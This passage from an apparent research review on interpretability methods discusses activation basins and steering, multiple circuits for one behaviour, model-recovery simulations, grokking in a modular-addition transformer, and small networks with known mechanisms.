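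Artificial activations drawn at random with the same averages and correlations as real ones mostly shared one basin, without a barrier between them. In new samples, barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the middle layers themselves stretch some parts of the path and compress others. It is weaker evidence for error correction, because a slow area shows that nearby states stay relatively close together, not that they return to where they would have been.

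Finlayson and colleagues also found that moving one token's activation into the "refusal" basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the steering strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the next basin.

| How they chose the strength | Non-Chinese next tokens, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese next tokens, other web text |
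|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Slowest point of the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen afterwards | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basins therefore help to predict which strength will work, but the improvement over one tuned strength is modest. That improvement may come from placing each activation near the usual position of Chinese text, whether or not a barrier matters. To test this, one could move each activation to the average Chinese position along the same direction, without measuring any basin.

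A border between two prompts also may not explain a behavioural threshold in a noise or steering sweep, because increasing the dose may move activations along a different path that never crosses the border. To find out, the researcher would need to record the activation at every dose and check, for each item, whether it crosses a border when the answer changes. If the crossing causes the change, keeping the activation on its original side should prevent the change.

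### Unnatural states and backup routes

Most points on these paths are states that no real text has produced, and the contrast between real and artificial activations suggests that a model may process such states differently from natural ones. Hold and set tests can also create unnatural states, for example by combining one component's clean value with high-dose values everywhere else.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B lowered its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.1. Zeroing them removed a constant signal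 that later layers depend on, and there was no sign that it removed information about any particular city. The 27% drop is therefore weak evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals. Replacing values with ones from real runs is usually safer than setting them to zero.

Backup routes cause the opposite error by hiding a component's effect. Earlier studies that Yavuz cites found attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the main ones, and later layers that compensate for a missing layer (the Hydra effect). Suppose the dose normally acts entirely through z, but holding z fixed activates a backup that restores a third of the effect. The calculation would then assign only 67% of the effect to z, although z carries all of it in an ordinary run.

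An edit can also activate a pathway that ordinary runs never use. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching, and argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics argued that edits to a chosen direction may work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the model's mechanism. Defenders of one such method replied, in part, that its explanations still allow researchers to predict and control the model. That defence is reasonable if the goal is control, but it does not help explain what produced a dose-response curve, because the curve came from runs without the edit.

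Testing several components separately and together can expose some backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a model with two parallel pathways, A and B, each sufficient for the behaviour, so a circuit containing only A or only B reproduces it. The paper shows that adding interventions on single components resolves the ambiguity in this case. If A were the only pathway, disabling it would stop the behaviour, but in the full model B keeps it going.

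### Several circuits for one behaviour

Larger networks offer many more alternatives. In one small network trained on exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 possible interpretations in terms of logic gates. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a common error.

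Yavuz tested whether separate sets of neurons could each change a model's answer, using three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's uncle, Scar. Copying 12 neurons' values from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and the same method worked on 28 of 32 questions across the models. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

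These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 logits. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons will change the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If it starts at 4, nine neurons are necessary and no two separate groups exist. The neurons work in the same way in both cases. Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.)

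The analyst's settings can matter even more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a search for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs lay mainly in different parts of the model, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits reflect some real structure, but a single search is poor evidence of where the behaviour is located.

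Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits may carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search with the same kind of token also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

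Mahale considered this explanation and found that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable, since their behaviour agreed little more than expected by chance. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the same search method, whereas Mahale changed the method, including how it scored a circuit. Each study covers few tasks, so neither shows how often different circuits implement different mechanisms.

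The same problem would affect a researcher who searched for circuits at a low and a high dose and found different ones. The difference could mean the model switches mechanisms between the two doses, or only that the search returned different members of a set of equivalent circuits. Repeating the search at each dose would show how much the circuits vary when the dose stays the same. Running each circuit at the other dose would then test for a switch, because a circuit that works equally well at both doses gives no reason to think the mechanism changed.

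## Tests on simulated data and on networks whose mechanism is known

The conflicting circuit searches in GPT-2 were hard to judge because nobody knew the true mechanism. Researchers can test their methods on data from a mechanism they programmed themselves, or on a small network whose mechanism has already been worked out.

### Model recovery

In model recovery, a researcher generates artificial data from each candidate mechanism, fits all the candidates to every data set, and counts how often the one that produced the data fits best. If it fits best no more often than chance, the planned experiment cannot distinguish between the candidates.

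The sharp and noisy populations share one aggregate curve. If the experiment uses new items at each dose and runs each item once, the two simulations produce data with the same distribution, so the choice between the candidates is correct half the time, however many items there are. With two runs per item, the choice becomes more accurate as the number of items grows.

The procedure has six steps:

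1. Write each candidate as a program whose output has the same form as the real data, with the same doses, items, runs and scoring rule.
2. Choose a range of parameter values for each candidate from a pilot or from earlier studies.
3. Generate many data sets from each candidate, with new parameter values each time.
4. Fit every candidate to every data set and pick the winner by one criterion.
5. Tabulate how often each candidate won for each true mechanism.
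6. If the right candidate wins too rarely, change the doses, items or runs and repeat the simulation.

Before collecting real data, the researcher should decide on the candidates, the design, the scoring rule, the rules for excluding runs, the criterion for comparing fits, and which results will count as inconclusive. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes the result can keep changing the criterion until another candidate fits best.

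Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give an example with five candidates for how people choose between two slot machines. The simplest presses buttons at random. The most complex learns from rewards and also tends to repeat earlier choices. They simulated 1,000 choices per data set and compared the fits by the Bayesian information criterion,

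BIC = −2·log L + k·log T

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted candidate, k its number of parameters and T the number of choices. The lowest score wins, so each extra parameter has to earn back a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9.

The random candidate always won on data it had generated, but the most complex candidate won on only 30% of its own data. When the complex candidate's parameters are small, it behaves almost like a simpler one, and the penalty then determines which wins. After a real experiment, the researcher knows which candidate won and has to infer which one produced the data. Despite its perfect recovery, the random candidate's win is much weaker evidence that it produced the data than a win by the most complex candidate. If all five candidates are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 54% chance that the random candidate produced the data when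 it wins, and a 97% chance for the most complex one.

These percentages depend on the simulated parameter values. Recovery improved when Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less random. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* reports a larger recovery test, with seven candidates, 7,000 data sets and 49,000 fits. For several parameters, the researchers discarded the 10% of values closest to zero, because a complex candidate with such values reduces to a simpler one. This is a sensible way to check that the fitting works, but the recovery rates would be too optimistic for any real participants whose values fall in the discarded range.

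The criterion used to choose between models also needs testing, because neither the AIC nor the BIC is best for every design. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of walking, found in simulations that the AIC, which usually has a smaller penalty, separated two candidate models better than the BIC. In Donner and Hardy's simulated learning curves, however, selection by the AIC produced far too many breaks.

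### How many items are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to distinguish the noise-only population from the mixed one at dose 5, where two runs of an item both change in 25% and 36% of cases. For N items, the standard error of a share q is

√(q(1 − q)/N)

With 200 items, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points at 25% and 3.4 at 36%, so the 11-point gap is more than three standard errors. With 50 items, the standard errors double to 6.1 and 6.8 points, and the two populations often give overlapping results. The table shows how often a simple cut-off would identify each population correctly.

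| Items | What the researcher counts | Cut-off for "mixed" | Correct if noise only | Correct if mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Both runs change | 61 or more | 95% | 96% |
| 50 | Both runs change | 16 or more | 84% | 77% |
| 50 | The two runs match | 31 or more | 94% | 96% |

The last row counts every item on which the runs agree, whether both answers changed or neither did. The runs agree on 50% of items in the noise-only population and 72% in the mixed one. This gap is twice as wide as with the first count, so 50 items work about as well as 200 did before.

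Counting matches also protects against a misjudged dose. If 60% of single runs change at the chosen dose instead of 50%, noise alone would make both runs change on 36% of items, the same figure the researcher expected from the mixed population. The share of items on which the two runs match would rise only from 50% to 52%.

A design can also allow for an inconclusive result. *Word length vs. lexical factors*, a study of memory for short and long words, set its sample size by simulating each hypothesis 10,000 times. The researchers would accept a hypothesis only if the data were more than three times as probable under it as under the other. If the effect was as large as earlier work suggested, experiments with 70 people would reach the right conclusion 88.9% of the time, no clear conclusion 10.4% of the time and the wrong one 0.7% of the time. A smaller true effect would lower the 88.9% figure.

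Good recovery on simulated data does not show that the candidates include the true mechanism. The table above assumes independent runs. If the runs are correlated, a noise-only population will look mixed, and the researcher will not see this problem in the simulation unless it included correlated runs as a third candidate.

The winning model may also fit well for the wrong reason. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated learner in a task where the better option becomes the worse one partway through. A model that repeats earlier choices fitted the learner's choices better than one that switches after a failure. But the first model ignores rewards, so when it generated its own choices, it could not reproduce the learner's change of preference. For a dose sweep, the equivalent check is to generate data from the winning model and compare them with the observed data on features that the fit did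 not use, such as the item curves or the agreement between runs.

### A network that adds on a circle

Simulated candidates contain only what the researcher thought to put in them. A trained network is a harder test because its mechanism came from training, but a small one can be simple enough to work out in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

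Researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

The finished network turns each number into angles on several circles and adds the angles. Its logit for a possible answer c to the sum a + b is approximately a weighted total of

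cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If c is right, all five cosines equal 1. With equal weights the total would be 5 for the right answer and about −2 for an answer that is off by one.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account by reading the weights and intervening on the network. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the MLP's output, the network did worse than guessing. Removing the other waves from the logits reduced its loss by 70%.

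They then used the known mechanism to define two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies kept in its logits. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
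| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circular mechanism therefore grew for thousands of epochs before it showed in the test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers. Test performance jumps once the general method can compete with that interference. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, then removes the memorised solution. The test loss, a continuous measure, also dropped suddenly, so scoring by the top answer cannot fully explain the jump.

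Some internal measures also changed abruptly. The Gini coefficient, which here measures how concentrated the weights are in a few frequencies, rose sharply in the last phase. A researcher who tracked only this coefficient would have reported a sudden internal change. Even in a network this well understood, whether the internal change looks gradual depends on which quantity is measured and on what scale.

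The two loss measures also depend on hindsight, because at epoch 5,000 nobody would have known which five frequencies to keep. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen.

According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. From this account they predicted two new effects, and experiments confirmed both. In "ungrokking", a network that generalises goes back to memorising when training continues on much less data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement is only partial. These confirmed predictions support the account much more strongly than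 another fit to the original curve would. Liu and others found that changing the size of the initial weights can produce or remove grokking, so the jump is not a fixed property of the task.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms, which they called the "Clock" and the "Pizza", in transformers trained on modular addition. High accuracy on the task therefore does not show that another network adds in the way Nanda and colleagues described.

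### Two solutions to one small task

An even smaller example lets us write both algorithms out. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained networks with one hidden layer on four inputs:

| Input | Right output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | 1 |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | −1 |
| (−1, −1, Δ) | 1 |

The first two coordinates form an exclusive-or problem, which a network can solve by using a separate hidden neuron for each of the four inputs. The third coordinate alone determines the answer, so a network can instead ignore the first two and use two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A real network has many neurons, but they fall into four groups in the first solution and two in the second. Both solutions give the right output on all four inputs.

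Whittington and Dorrell (2026) use this task in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* to argue that the responses of single neurons can reveal a network's algorithm. The network uses the shortcut if a neuron responds to two inputs with the same third coordinate, and it has learned the exclusive-or solution if the neuron responds to only one input.

Which solution a network learns depends on Δ. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how fast a network would learn each one, and found that trained networks followed the faster. The shortcut becomes faster when Δ exceeds √(2/3), or about 0.82. Whittington and Dorrell instead calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that each solution needs:

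shortcut: 4/Δ

exclusive-or: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

At Δ = 0.5 these are 8.0 and 5.3, and at Δ = 1 they are 4.0 and 4.6. Setting them equal gives 2 + Δ² = 4Δ², so Δ = √(2/3) again. Learning speed and weight cost therefore predict the same switching point, so finding the switch there cannot show which of them causes it.

Behaviour can also separate the two algorithms in this case, as looking at the neurons did, but only with a new input in which the cues conflict. In the input (1, 1, −Δ) with Δ = 0.5, the first two coordinates point to one answer and the third points to the other. The shortcut outputs −1 for this input, while the exclusive-or solution outputs about 0.56.

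### Networks trained to make the same mistakes

In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) start from behaviour and look for a mechanism that could produce it. In the memory task they study, a person or monkey sees two coloured items, waits, and then reports the colour of whichever item a cue indicates. Sometimes they report the other item's colour, which researchers call a swap error.

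The researchers trained recurrent networks (which update an internal state over time) to reproduce the whole distribution of answers, including swap errors. Real data were too scarce, so they used artificial data from a statistical model of these errors. They tuned that model by hand to show typical patterns rather than fitting it to a behavioural data set.

They then compared the networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. Before the cue, the neural activity for the two items' colours lay in perpendicular planes, and after the cue the planes became nearly parallel. Networks trained to make swap errors on 5% to 10% of trials showed the same rapid and lasting alignment. In networks trained only to answer correctly, the planes did not align fully. In networks trained by the new method on data without swaps, they did not align as quickly, so the method alone does not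 account for the match.

The comparison shows that detailed errors can rule out networks that average performance would not. The monkeys may still use a different mechanism from the surviving network's, since other networks might produce the same errors and alignment. Radmard and colleagues also predict that swap errors should be more common on trials where the two planes are already more aligned before the cue. No one had tested this prediction when they published, and a failed test could count against their network.

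### From small systems to large models

Small systems are most useful for refuting general rules. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the claim that a jump in accuracy always means a jump in the underlying mechanism, and results from larger models cannot change that. The effects of averaging and scoring follow from arithmetic that does not depend on model size. Barez and colleagues say that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

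Positive findings from small networks carry over less well to large models. Nanda and colleagues note that their network solves one simple task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks. Their analysis took extensive manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks trained on that task. A method that correctly identifies the only circuit in a small network may fail in a large model where other circuits can perform the same function.

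Single neurons may also become harder to interpret as tasks grow. In a second task, Jarvis and colleagues trained networks to report different properties of an object depending on the context. The networks reused the same neurons across contexts, and reused them more as the researchers added contexts and hidden layers. Whittington and Dorrell expect a few constraints, such as a limit on energy use, to keep neurons informative in brains, but describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

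Researchers could narrow the gap by planting a known mechanism in a large model. For instance, they could add a steering vector during a noise sweep. In one version, the vector's strength would rise steadily with the noise. In another, the vector would switch on at full strength, at a different noise level for each item. They would adjust the two versions until the aggregate curves matched, then ask an analyst who did not know which was which to tell them apart. If the analyst failed, there would be little reason to trust the analyst's method on a learned mechanism. Success would be weaker evidence, because a planted switch is probably cleaner than anything training produces.
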